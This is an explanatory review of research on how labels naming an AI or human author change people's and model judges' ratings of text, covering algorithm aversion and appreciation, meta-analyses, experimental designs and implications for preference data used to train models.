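# How labels naming an AI or human author change ratings of answers

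## What an authorship label is and how its effect is measured

An authorship label is a statement, true or false, about who or what produced a text. It can be a byline, the words "AI-generated" above an answer, or the name of a chatbot at the top of a window. People and language models often rate the same text differently when the label changes.

Suppose two people rate the same answer to a health question from 1 to 7. The first sees it with the authorship label "Human-authored" and gives it a 5. The second sees it with the label "AI-generated" and gives it a 4. The one-point difference might come from the raters, since some people mark harder than others. But if researchers randomly assign several hundred people to see one label or the other, the two groups will have roughly the same mix of strict and lenient raters. The difference between the groups' average ratings then estimates the label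 effect, which is the change in rating that the label alone causes.

Labeling an answer as AI-written can raise or lower its ratings. Research on advice from algorithms has documented both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is as good or better. Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), means that people give the same advice more weight when they are told it comes from an algorithm.

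Label effects matter to AI developers because developers train or rank models using preference data, which are recorded choices or ratings of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgments of a model's answers, typically trains a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This procedure does not separate raters' judgments of the words from their reactions to the label. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) warn in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* that raters who favour text they believe a human wrote could pass that bias on to models in this way.

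Much preference data comes from pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Enough of these votes produce a ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes of this kind, and *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) calls it the field's most widely cited model leaderboard. Blinded collection hides the author or model from the rater, and open collection shows it.

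The rater may also be a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, usually used because human raters are slow and expensive. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and sometimes a line about the source, so an experimenter can change only that line. Researchers have long suspected model judges of self-preference, a tendency to rate their own output higher than its quality warrants. A judge might do this because of something in the wording of its own text or because the label names it as the author, and researchers can distinguish these causes only by varying the text and the label separately.

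### Four labelling conditions

A full experiment would present the same texts in four ways. The first has no label. The second has a true label, which names the real author. The third swaps the labels, so AI text appears as human-written and human text as AI-written. The fourth has a placebo label, a line that looks like an authorship label and sits in the same place but names no author. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with model judges on health answers, gave the models a placebo source line containing only the word "TAG". Most experiments use only two or three of the four conditions.

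The true-source effect is the difference in ratings between human-written and AI-written texts shown under the same label or no label. The label effect is the difference in ratings between a text shown under its true label and the same text shown under the swapped label. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "factual author" and "presumed author".

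Comparing ratings given without labels to ratings given with true labels measures the effect of honest disclosure. Because the labels are true, Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, could study advertising copy without deceiving raters. But this comparison can't show how raters would respond to human-written copy labeled as AI, because they never see that combination.

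A placebo label controls for the possibility that a source line of any kind makes raters more careful or takes up their attention. The difference between no label and a placebo measures that effect, and the difference between a placebo and a real label measures what the words "human" or "AI" add. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested a human label, an AI label and no label on the same short stories. They acknowledge that the unlabelled version dropped the author line altogether, so it lacked both the line and the information about who wrote the story. They suggest "Author: Anonymous" as a neutral line, though it may not be neutral, since readers may well picture an anonymous author as a person.

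*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of varying only one factor in experiments with pictures of faces, and the same limits apply to text. If only the picture varies, viewers form their own beliefs about its origin, and the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the belief. If only the label varies, over a single set of real photographs, the experiment cannot show whether people respond differently to AI-made faces, or what happens when an AI-made face carries a human label.

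When there are more than two possible authors, a text can be given more than one false label. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three models score one another's blog posts with no label, with the true label, and in two conditions with false labels.

### Splitting a rating into parts

A simple model keeps these comparisons straight:

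rating = quality of the text + label term + interaction of label and text + noise

"Quality" here means whatever raters respond to in the text itself, including length and layout, and it may not match correctness. Sun and colleagues had experts check that the AI answers matched the human ones in length, format and relevance, so that differences in these features would not be mistaken for an effect of the source. The label term is how much a label raises or lowers the rating of any text, and it is zero when there is no label. The interaction is how much the label's effect differs between texts, for instance when "AI-generated" lowers ratings more for a text that already sounds mechanical. Noise is everything else, including how strict the rater is, and it averages out over many raters.

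The following ratings are invented averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, for one human-written and one AI-written answer to the same question.

| Invented ratings | No label | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answer | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| AI-written answer | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

In the model, the two qualities are 4.8 and 5.2. A human label adds 0.2 to an answer's rating, and an AI label subtracts 0.2. The model has one interaction, in which the AI label lowers the rating of the AI-written answer by a further 0.4.

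The human-written answer scores 5.0 and the AI-written one 4.6 when both carry true labels, but without labels the AI-written answer leads by 0.4. The same raters would therefore rank the two authors in opposite orders on the same texts, depending on whether they saw the labels.

To see where the lead under true labels comes from, write HH for the average rating of the human-written text under a human label, HA for the human-written text under an AI label, and AH and AA for the AI-written text under the same two labels. The first letter is the text and the second is the label. Adding and subtracting HA gives

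HH − AA = (HA − AA) + (HH − HA)

The first bracket is a true-source effect because it compares two texts under the same label, and the second is a label effect because it compares two labels on the same text. The human–AI gap under true labels is always the sum of these two effects, so an experiment that uses only true labels cannot separate them.

With the invented figures, the true-source effect is 0 and the label effect is 0.4. Using AH as the intermediate step instead gives a true-source effect of −0.4 and a label effect of 0.8. Both routes total 0.4, but they split it differently because of the interaction. Averaging the two routes gives a label effect of 0.6 and a true-source effect of −0.2, which also total 0.4. An experimenter who reports only those averages hides the fact that the AI label lowered one text's rating by 0.8 and the other's by 0.4.

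Under this model, labels do little harm to preference data when both answers in a pair carry the same label, as when a developer compares two drafts from one AI system. The label term is then equal on both sides and drops out of the comparison, so the label can affect the choice only by interacting with something that differs between the answers. The risk of distortion is greatest when the labels differ within a pair or when someone compares scores across authors.

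### Penalty, premium and the unlabelled rater

"Bias against AI" can mean an AI penalty, where labelling a text as AI-written lowers its rating below the unlabelled level, or a human premium, where labelling it as human-written raises its rating above that level. The AI-written answer in the table scores 5.4 under the human label and 4.6 under the AI label, but these two scores alone can't show which reaction caused the difference. The difference would be entirely a penalty if raters gave the unlabelled answer 5.4, and entirely a premium if they gave it 4.6. Zhang and Gosline could argue for favouritism towards humans rather than aversion to AI only because some of their raters saw the copy with no mention of either.

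Mitrevska and colleagues note that disclosure rules for synthetic media require a label only on AI-made items. Under such a rule, AI-made work is subject to any penalty the AI label causes, while human work has no label that could raise its ratings. Labelling some items may still affect the rest. Mitrevska and colleagues also cite research in which warnings on some items made the unlabelled ones seem more credible.

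Ratings given without a label are an imperfect baseline because people who see no label still guess whether a human or an AI made the work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which people judged whether pictures were human-made and named a favourite. Respondents were more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite. This association doesn't show whether liking a picture influenced the guess or the reverse, but either way respondents held beliefs about the maker that nobody had given them. Similarly, when Todasco and Cesare's readers guessed how long a text took to write, those shown no label guessed about half as long as those shown the human label and about twelve times as long as those shown the AI label.

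On the simplest account, an unlabelled rating is an average of the two labelled ratings, weighted by how likely the rater thinks it is that a human wrote the answer. The 5.2 in the table would then come from raters who put that chance at 75%. Raters who put it at 95% would give the same answer 5.36, and the experimenter would report almost entirely an AI penalty. Raters who put it at 5% would give it 4.64, and the experimenter would report almost entirely a human premium. The gap between the two labelled ratings is 0.8 in every case. A finding of "penalty, no premium" may therefore reflect what readers assume about unsigned text as much as how they feel about machines, and that assumption has probably shifted as AI text has spread.

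The measured effect of a label also depends on what experimenters tell or ask the blind raters. Zhu and colleagues asked theirs to guess which of two texts was human before choosing between them, so the raters were already thinking about authorship when they chose. Haverals and Martin did not mention AI in the blind version. Zhang and Gosline ran one baseline in which raters were told nothing about authorship and another in which they knew that AI might be involved but not in which pieces.

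### Why published effect sizes do not line up

Comparing a pair of answers complicates the arithmetic further because labels can change both ratings. In the invented table, the AI-written answer leads by 0.4 without labels. True labels raise the human answer by 0.2 and lower the AI answer by 0.6, so the AI answer trails by 0.4, a swing of 0.8. Under swapped labels it leads by 0.8, a swing of 1.2 from true labels. The second swing is larger because adding labels moves each rating only from its unlabelled level to one end of its range, while swapping them moves both ratings from one end to the other in opposite directions. The gap therefore changes by the sum of the two full label effects (0.4 and 0.8).

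Haverals and Martin measure attribution bias, which is how much more often raters choose a text, in their case the AI-written one, under swapped labels than under true ones. If a text's share of the votes depends on its lead through the logistic curve that many ranking systems use, 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), the AI-written answer wins 60% of votes without labels, 40% under true labels and 69% under swapped ones. One researcher could then report a label effect of 20 percentage points by comparing true labels with no labels, and another could report an attribution bias of 29 points by comparing swapped labels with true ones, even if their raters had identical attitudes.

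The attribution bias also depends on how well matched the texts are, because a label can change more votes when the contest is close. If the AI-written answer had led by 2 points without labels, the same label terms would have raised its share of votes only from 77% to 92%, an attribution bias of 15 points.

Studies also differ in their units and label wording. Zhu and colleagues express changes relative to the blind score, so they report a rise from 48.8% to 64.8% in one task as 32.9% rather than 16 percentage points. A human label that names a particular person may also affect ratings through that person's reputation. Haverals and Martin's first labels named Raymond Queneau, a celebrated French novelist, and "GPT-4". They reran the experiment on model judges with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" to check that Queneau's fame did not explain the effect. *AI labeling reduces the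 perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites evidence that wording and presentation change how users understand a label, and concludes that every study should specify its label's format. Comparing two published effect sizes requires knowing the conditions, unit and label used in each.

### One label per rater, or both

Experiments also differ in how many of the labels each rater sees. Each of Todasco and Cesare's participants read one story, under one label or none. Zhang and Gosline's raters each scored ten pieces, all from the same kind of source. Raters in such designs have little reason to suspect that the experiment is about the label. They may also miss the label. About one in seven of Todasco and Cesare's readers could not correctly identify it afterwards. Differences in how strictly people rate add noise to the comparison, so these designs need more raters.

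Sun and colleagues showed each person both labels, but never on the same answer, because remembering the first reading could affect the second. Each rater's scores under the two labels can then be compared. However, raters may notice the contrast and give the ratings they think the study expects, or try too hard to be fair. Psychologists call cues that suggest a study's hypothesis demand characteristics. The risk is greater when one person rates the same work before and after learning that AI made it, a design that Chen and colleagues cite from research on images. Pairwise comparison with labels shows the rater both labels at once, even when each person takes part in only one condition, as in Haverals and Martin's first experiment.

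The right design depends on the case the experimenter cares about. Someone who reads a single chatbot's answers all day sees one label, while a voter on a leaderboard that displayed model names would see two. Model judges are easier to test under several labelling conditions, because a model that starts afresh on each item has no memory of the last one. In their second experiment, Haverals and Martin could therefore show every model every story with no labels, true labels and swapped labels in turn.

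## When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

In most experiments on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, people predict something, such as a student's career or a song's place in the charts, and can rely on a person or a machine. The machine is usually a statistical formula rather than a chatbot. Two sets of experiments, published four years apart, popularized the two terms, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

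### Betting on a forecaster after seeing its mistakes

Statistical formulas usually predict better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. People often choose the human forecaster anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected this is because people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

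In three of the five studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read an applicant's details, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted the applicant's eventual percentile among classmates. A statistical model built on the same information also predicted this percentile. In the other two studies, participants estimated where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing airline passengers. The admissions studies had 361, 206 and 354 participants in a university laboratory, and the airline studies had 410 and 1,036 participants online.

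Four of the studies randomly split people into four groups. One group saw how a human's practice forecasts compared with the true results, another saw how the model's did, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the human's later forecasts or the model's. The human forecaster was the participant, except in the final study, where it was a stranger who had done the task earlier. The measure is the share of people who chose the model.

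Everyone should have bet on the model, since the human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the largest study, reports that 54% of people who had seen no forecasts bet on the model, as did 60% of those who had seen only their own. The share was 44% among people who had seen only the model's forecasts and 42% among those who had seen both, even though the model had beaten about nine in ten of that last group during practice.

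The evidence is slightly weaker for people who had seen the model outperform them. When Dietvorst and colleagues excluded participants who had matched or beaten the model during practice, the drop was still statistically significant in three of the four studies, but not in the smaller airline study.

Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it more than seeing their own mistakes lowered their confidence in their own forecasts. In the large airline study, people rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence in the model was 3.75 among those who had seen no results and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.92 among those who had seen no results and 2.78 among those who had seen only their own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

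Disappointment may be part of the explanation, because people start with unrealistically high expectations of the model. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to manage 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. Participants who saw the model's results expected about half as many exact hits from it, and those who saw their own results expected about half as many from themselves, so people did learn from their own errors. But disappointment can't fully explain the choice, because most people who had seen only the model's results bet on themselves even though they still expected it to get 15 states exactly right and themselves only 9.

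In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. Someone who believes this may expect an algorithm to keep making an error that a person would correct.

The humans and the model in Dietvorst's studies made different mistakes, so they are not strictly comparable. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, made the mistakes identical. In one of their two studies, 594 people read about a college that tested an admissions reviewer on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The reviewer missed 16 of the 30. On a scale from 1 to 6, readers' combined rating of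 seriousness and concern averaged 5.01 when the reviewer was described as an algorithm and 4.23 when it was described as a human officer, a difference due to the label.

Those averages come from a version of the story in which the college normally used human officers. In another version, algorithms had done the job for ten years and most of the sector used them. The averages were closer in that version, at 4.91 and 4.60. People may therefore judge algorithms harshly partly because they are new. If so, that part of the harshness should fade as people get used to AI.

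### Giving more weight to the same advice

Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice but varied its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, who weighed 164 pounds. They then saw the advice "163 pounds" and could revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged earlier guesses.

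The measure was weight on advice, which is how far people move towards the advice as a fraction of how far they could have moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, then moved to 152 after being advised 163, would score 9/20, or 0.45. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm averaged 0.45. The average for advice from other people was 0.30, which would have moved the same person to 149.

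Logg and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks, including some that seem poorly suited to a machine.

| Task | People | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a man's weight, with one person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

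In the last of these experiments, another 52 people chose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of them picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 0.12 less.

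The human advisers were random survey participants, so they were weak competition for the algorithm. Logg and colleagues deliberately avoided expert advisers because nobody knows how much weight a single doctor's opinion deserves, and a patient who prefers the doctor to a computer may be choosing sensibly. Their results therefore don't show how an algorithm would fare against a doctor or a professional writer.

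People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was the guess of one person picked at random from 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on all 314 guesses. For the best accuracy, participants should have moved halfway towards the single guess (a weight of 0.5) and all the way to the algorithm's (a weight of 1). They gave weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they underweighted the person's guess by 0.26 and the algorithm's advice by 0.66.

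### How both results can be true

Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Neither did Dietvorst's control group, and 54% of them chose the model in the large airline study, so the two sets of experiments roughly agree about people who know nothing of an algorithm's record. The aversion appeared when Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's errors. Logg and colleagues make this point themselves, and complain that other researchers cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

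People's choices also depend on who the human is. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, none of whom saw any results first. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate; in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on the 5-point scale), while confidence in the human was 2.53 for another participant and 2.86 for oneself. The second group seems to have chosen the algorithm less often because people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger, not because they had less confidence in the algorithm.

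Other experiments fit this account. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that, among 249 people who were given logic questions with an AI system's advice, those who overestimated their own performance relied on the system too little. Logg and colleagues compared how 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants made forecasts, including some about world events. The professionals discounted advice from both people and algorithms, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, so a little control over the result may be enough to satisfy them.

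But people's preference for their own judgment can't explain the effect of seeing errors. In the last of the 2015 studies, people chose between the model and a stranger, and those who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it.

A third difference is how objective the task seems. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that making a task seem more objective increases trust in the algorithm. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a short article for practitioners, they explain that people believe machines can use logic but not emotion or intuition, and so expect machines to do worse on tasks where a human would use them.

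Logg's dating experiment does not fit this view well, since guessing whom someone will find attractive seems highly subjective. This may be because participants were predicting someone else's score on a scale from 1 to 100 rather than expressing their own taste, and people may treat that as forecasting whatever the subject. If so, people might take an algorithm's advice on which film will sell the most tickets but still prefer a friend's advice on which film to watch tonight.

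### The meta-analyses of 2025

Two teams pooled this research in 2025. Both report their results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. In Logg's first experiment, the averages differed by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was 0.42. Below, a positive d means people favoured the AI, and a negative d means they favoured the human.

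Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, examined how consumers' resistance to AI depends on context, time and research method. They drew on 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, a small effect against AI. If ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 had a standard deviation of 1.5, this would be a gap of about 0.3 points. If responses followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favorable than a randomly chosen response to the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

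Responses to AI vary widely around the average. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a body, such as robots, and less negatively to AI assistants and plain algorithms. People resisted AI more in transport and public safety than in business and management. The effects were smaller in studies closer to real-life conditions, which suggests that some of the aversion in the literature comes from artificial laboratory set-ups.

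Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to test a theory they call the Capability–Personalization Framework. In this theory, people favour AI only if they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they favour the human. The average d was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere.

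MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or dating a painting, which meet both conditions. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, where AI does at least as well as people but the task feels personal. The same task can also feel personal to some people and not to others. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work for a machine, while the applicants feel it is about them.

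This explains more than the contrast between objective and subjective tasks. In their supplement, Qin and colleagues replaced one or both of their conditions with ratings of how much logical reasoning and how much emotion a task involves, and none of the combinations reliably predicted appreciation. Tasks high in reasoning and low in emotion had an average d of −0.17. This suggests that people may not want a machine to do a task even when it seems suited to one, although logical reasoning is not quite what Castelo and colleagues mean by objectivity.

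The theory predicts averages better than it predicts single studies. With eight outliers removed, the supplement gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 for tasks that meet both conditions, so a new study of such a task could easily find no preference or a slight aversion. Also, a panel of coders rated each task, rather than the participants themselves. The experiments go back to 2000, and participants then may have had a very different idea of what a computer could do.

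Only one of the two meta-analyses reports that aversion to algorithms has declined over time. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses have become steadily less negative, especially judgments of performance and competence, and that aversion is close to zero in the most recent years. Qin and colleagues also tested publication year, but it isn't among the factors they single out as making a difference. The two results are compatible, because Qin and colleagues pooled articles from 2000 to 2022 and so missed nearly all research since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The decline fits Tariq's finding that people judge an algorithm's errors less harshly once it is the usual method.

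The teams do contradict each other about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worst to robots. The two teams may have collected studies of different robots doing different jobs, but a disagreement this basic is a reason to be cautious about either team's finer comparisons.

### From relying on a source to rating its answer

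Most of these experiments measure which source people would rely on, which is different from how good they think a text is. Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster before seeing the forecasts that would determine their bonus, so they were judging how well it would do. Someone who rates an answer can read the finished answer first. Logg's participants did see the advice, but a figure like 163 pounds contains almost nothing to evaluate, so its source is the main clue to its quality. Readers of a three-paragraph answer to a health question can judge its reasons and tone, so they may need the label less, though a suspicious reader also has more to find fault with.

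How highly people rate an answer can also differ from how much they rely on it. A patient might give an AI system's explanation of a diagnosis full marks for clarity and still follow the doctor. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. A rating is closer to an attitude, so estimating the AI penalty in ratings from what people rely on may overestimate it.

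Only a few of the articles that Qin and colleagues pooled deal with labelled writing, and several of those are about computer-generated news, so the pooled averages are a poor guide to how much a label changes ratings of a chatbot's answer. The research is more useful for predicting where a label will lower ratings most. If Dietvorst and Tariq are right, a visible mistake should lower an answer's rating more under an AI label than under a human one, and an experimenter could test this by planting the same error under both labels. If the capability–personalization account is right, the AI label should lower ratings of advice about a reader's marriage more than ratings of an explanation of compound interest.

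Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, used a task closer to rating answers than those in most of this literature. Participants in her preregistered online experiment evaluated answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm was the source. They did not systematically favour the human answers. This is evidence against a general dislike of machine-written text, although questions about economics, even subjective ones, probably feel less personal than questions about one's own health.

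## How people rate text when told that AI wrote it

In all the main experiments on labelled writing, labels helped human authors relative to AI. The results differ on the size of the effect and on whether people mark AI down, mark humans up, or both. The AI texts came from models released between late 2022 and 2024, so the findings on the relative quality of human and AI writing are out of date. The findings on labels may be less out of date, but they also depend on what people thought of AI at the time.

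### Adding a true label to an unlabelled text

An experiment can separate a penalty for the AI label from a premium for the human label only if some raters see no label and raters score each text on its own instead of choosing between two. Two of the main experiments met both conditions, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Zhang and Gosline recruited ten professional writers from a large consulting firm to write advertisements for five products, such as an air fryer, and messages for five campaigns, such as one for recycling. GPT-4 wrote texts for the same products and campaigns in 2023. For two further sets of texts, either the professional or GPT-4 wrote the final version after seeing the other's draft. The 1,203 online raters imagined that they were the seller or the campaign's client. They rated their satisfaction with each text from 1 to 7 and gave the most they would pay for it,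 up to $1,000.

Without labels, GPT-4's copy averaged 5.29 for satisfaction and the professionals' copy 4.93. Labels that correctly named the author raised the professionals' score by 0.09 and the price raters would pay for their copy by about 20%. GPT-4's score fell by 0.05, which could easily be chance, and the price for its copy barely changed. GPT-4 still led by about 0.2 points. Zhang and Gosline concluded that people favour humans rather than dislike AI.

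The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. The p-value for GPT-4's change implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with an AI penalty larger than the human premium. Satisfaction with the copy that GPT-4 finalised from a professional's draft also rose by 0.08, almost as much as the human premium, but not statistically significantly.

The premium may be less certain than it looks. Its reported test statistic implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.03, but Zhang and Gosline's comparison of unlabelled GPT-4 and human copy, with groups of about the same size, implies one of about 0.06. If 0.06 is closer to the true value, a rise of 0.09 could be due to chance. The rise in price would still be significant after a similar correction, but only barely.

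Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, found a ratings penalty and no premium when readers were told about AI assistance. They collected 407 essays and short stories of 200–250 words from online workers. Some workers wrote alone, some had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) edit their draft, and some had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of these pieces from 1 to 5 stars, and about half learned how the writer had used ChatGPT.

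Raters gave both essays and stories fewer stars when they knew that ChatGPT had written the first draft. Knowing that ChatGPT had only edited the text significantly lowered the ratings of stories but not of essays. Knowing that the writer had worked alone made no significant difference.

The penalty was larger among raters who were confident in their own writing. They took 0.32 stars off essays that ChatGPT had drafted and 0.26 off stories. Less confident raters took 0.23 off the essays and did not significantly change their ratings of the stories. Familiarity with ChatGPT had a less consistent effect. The lower ratings of AI-drafted work came mainly from people who knew ChatGPT less well, while the lower ratings of AI-edited stories came mainly from people who knew it well.

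Li and colleagues suggest that raters give a writer less credit when AI has done much of the work. Their procedure may have encouraged this, because raters also decided whether to shortlist each writer for a bonus. A rater who thinks an essay is excellent may still not want to reward someone who had ChatGPT draft it. A developer collecting preference data usually wants raters to judge the text rather than the author's effort, so this part of the penalty might be smaller when no writer stands to be paid.

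Disclosure also made raters disagree more about the same text, and the increase was significant for AI-drafted essays and AI-edited stories. A developer who shows labels may therefore get lower and noisier ratings, and need more raters for the same precision. Disclosure also reduced the number of AI-drafted essays ranked in the top 10% and 20%, but it barely changed the rankings of stories.

### Choosing between two labelled texts

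Zhu and colleagues found the largest effects. They had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers choose between a human-written and an AI-written text, judging which of two Wikipedia introductions was more readable, which of two summaries of a news article was better, or which of two paragraphs argued a position better. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B produced the AI texts in August 2024, at lengths similar to the human ones. Each task had 600 pairs under each labelling condition, and three workers judged each pair, for 16,200 choices in all.

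A text's preference score is the number of workers, from 0 to 3, who chose it over the other text in its pair. Zhu and colleagues average these scores over the 600 pairs. Without labels, the human-written Wikipedia introductions averaged about 1.46 out of 3, meaning that 48.8% of workers chose them.

| Share choosing the human-written text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
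| Wikipedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The abstract's "over 30%" is the relative rise from the first column to the second, a difference of 15 or 16 percentage points. The paper's text gives a relative rise of 26.1% for the persuasive paragraphs, but the rise calculated from the shares in its results table is 30.3%.

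Swapping the labels had an even larger effect. The AI-written texts were chosen 35–39% of the time under true labels and 68–77% under swapped ones, an attribution bias of 32–37 points. The people in Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style had a bias of only 13.7 points, choosing the AI text 47.8% of the time under true labels and 61.5% under swapped ones.

Zhu and colleagues' abstract says that raters could not tell AI text from human text without labels. This holds for the Wikipedia introductions and persuasive paragraphs, where about half of the guesses were wrong. But raters identified the human-written news summary 57% of the time, which is well above chance for 1,800 guesses. They also preferred the AI summary when it was unlabelled, so they could sometimes recognise the AI's work and still like it better.

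*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. The study was an online survey, although its abstract calls it a field experiment. Its 846 paid participants saw questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as why bugs fly into lights and how to undo a recent change in the programming tool Git. Each question came with one human answer and one from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B. Participants chose the human answer 29% of the time when they didn't know the sources and 33% when they did.

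People still chose the AI answers two thirds of the time after disclosure, so the paper's title is misleading. The human answers averaged 265 words, while the averages for the four models ranged from 283 to 351, so people may have preferred the AI answers partly because they were longer.

The small shift towards human answers is probably real, but the paper's significance tests are unreliable. They group answers by the participant's gender to allow for similarities within each group. This method needs many groups, and there were at most three. A simple comparison of the two shares gives a difference of 3.6 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5. That standard error is probably too small, because each person contributed four or five answers.

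Labels change fewer votes when one side is far ahead, but this doesn't explain why Zhu's effect was so much larger. On the logistic curve that many ranking systems use, a label effect as strong as the one in Zhu's Wikipedia task would have raised the human share from 29% to about 44%, but it rose only to 33%. Zhu's workers may have used the label to choose between two similar paragraphs, while a person who wants to know how to undo a change in Git has more reason to care which answer is clearer.

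Neither of these experiments can show whether the AI label lowered people's opinion of a text or the human label raised it. The two labels always appeared together, so someone who dislikes AI and someone who admires human writers would make the same choice.

### Attempts to remove the effect in creative writing

Early evidence suggested that the label mattered only for some kinds of creative writing. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) reported that disclosing AI's role had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems. They suggested that people may object to AI when the content seems distinctly human.

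Further testing did not support that explanation. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments from March 2023 to June 2024. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) gives the total number of participants as 27,491. In the basic design, each person read one piece of creative writing after being told that either AI or a human had written it. The texts in all but the last experiment came from ChatGPT, at first the early 2023 version and later GPT-4.

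The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine summary of the research, gives a Cohen's d of 0.24 and reports a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. Zehnle and colleagues found a similar effect size (d = 0.21) for consumers' resistance to AI in general.

Raj and colleagues tried many ways to reduce the effect:

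- **Characters.** In an experiment with 2,739 people, the AI label did less harm to stories about aliens than to stories about humans. A second experiment with 3,510 people did not reproduce this, and found that the label did more harm to stories about animals.
- **Standard of judgment.** Some of 3,590 readers judged a story's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence. The label effect was about the same in both groups.
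- **Beliefs about AI.** Some of 1,526 participants read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. This didn't reduce the effect.
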